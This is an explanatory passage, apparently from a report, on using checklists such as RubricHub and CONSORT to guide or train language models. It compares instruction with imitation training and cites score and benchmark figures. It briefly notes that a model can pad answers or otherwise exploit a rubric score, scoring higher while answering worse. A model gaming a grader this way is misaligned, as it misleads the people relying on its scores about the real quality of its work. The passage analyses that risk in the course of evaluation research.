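Instruction has an advantage in this comparison because many RubricHub criteria contain the answer. One of them requires a statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and a model given this criterion only needs to repeat it. CONSORT items don't contain a trial's results, but the model can find those in the paper, and a developer can include the list with every request because it stays the same. Meeting more of the rubric doesn't prove that the answers were better, and an instructed model could pad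 its answers too.

A developer can also use a checklist to choose examples for the model to imitate. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes a model trained this way on RubricHub's published answers, each the highest-scoring of six attempts. Training raised its appropriateness score from 54.1 to 66.3, and its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. However, it lost about five points on graduate-level science questions and nearly six on medical exam questions. Part of its gain may also be due to the skill of whatever wrote the examples.

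A model trained by imitation has no running score to exploit, though a poor rubric would still select poor examples. A developer could generate several summaries of each trial, discard any with a misleading conclusion, and train the model on the most complete of the rest. People could check a sample of the chosen summaries before training, which they can't do with the millions of answers a model writes during reinforcement learning.
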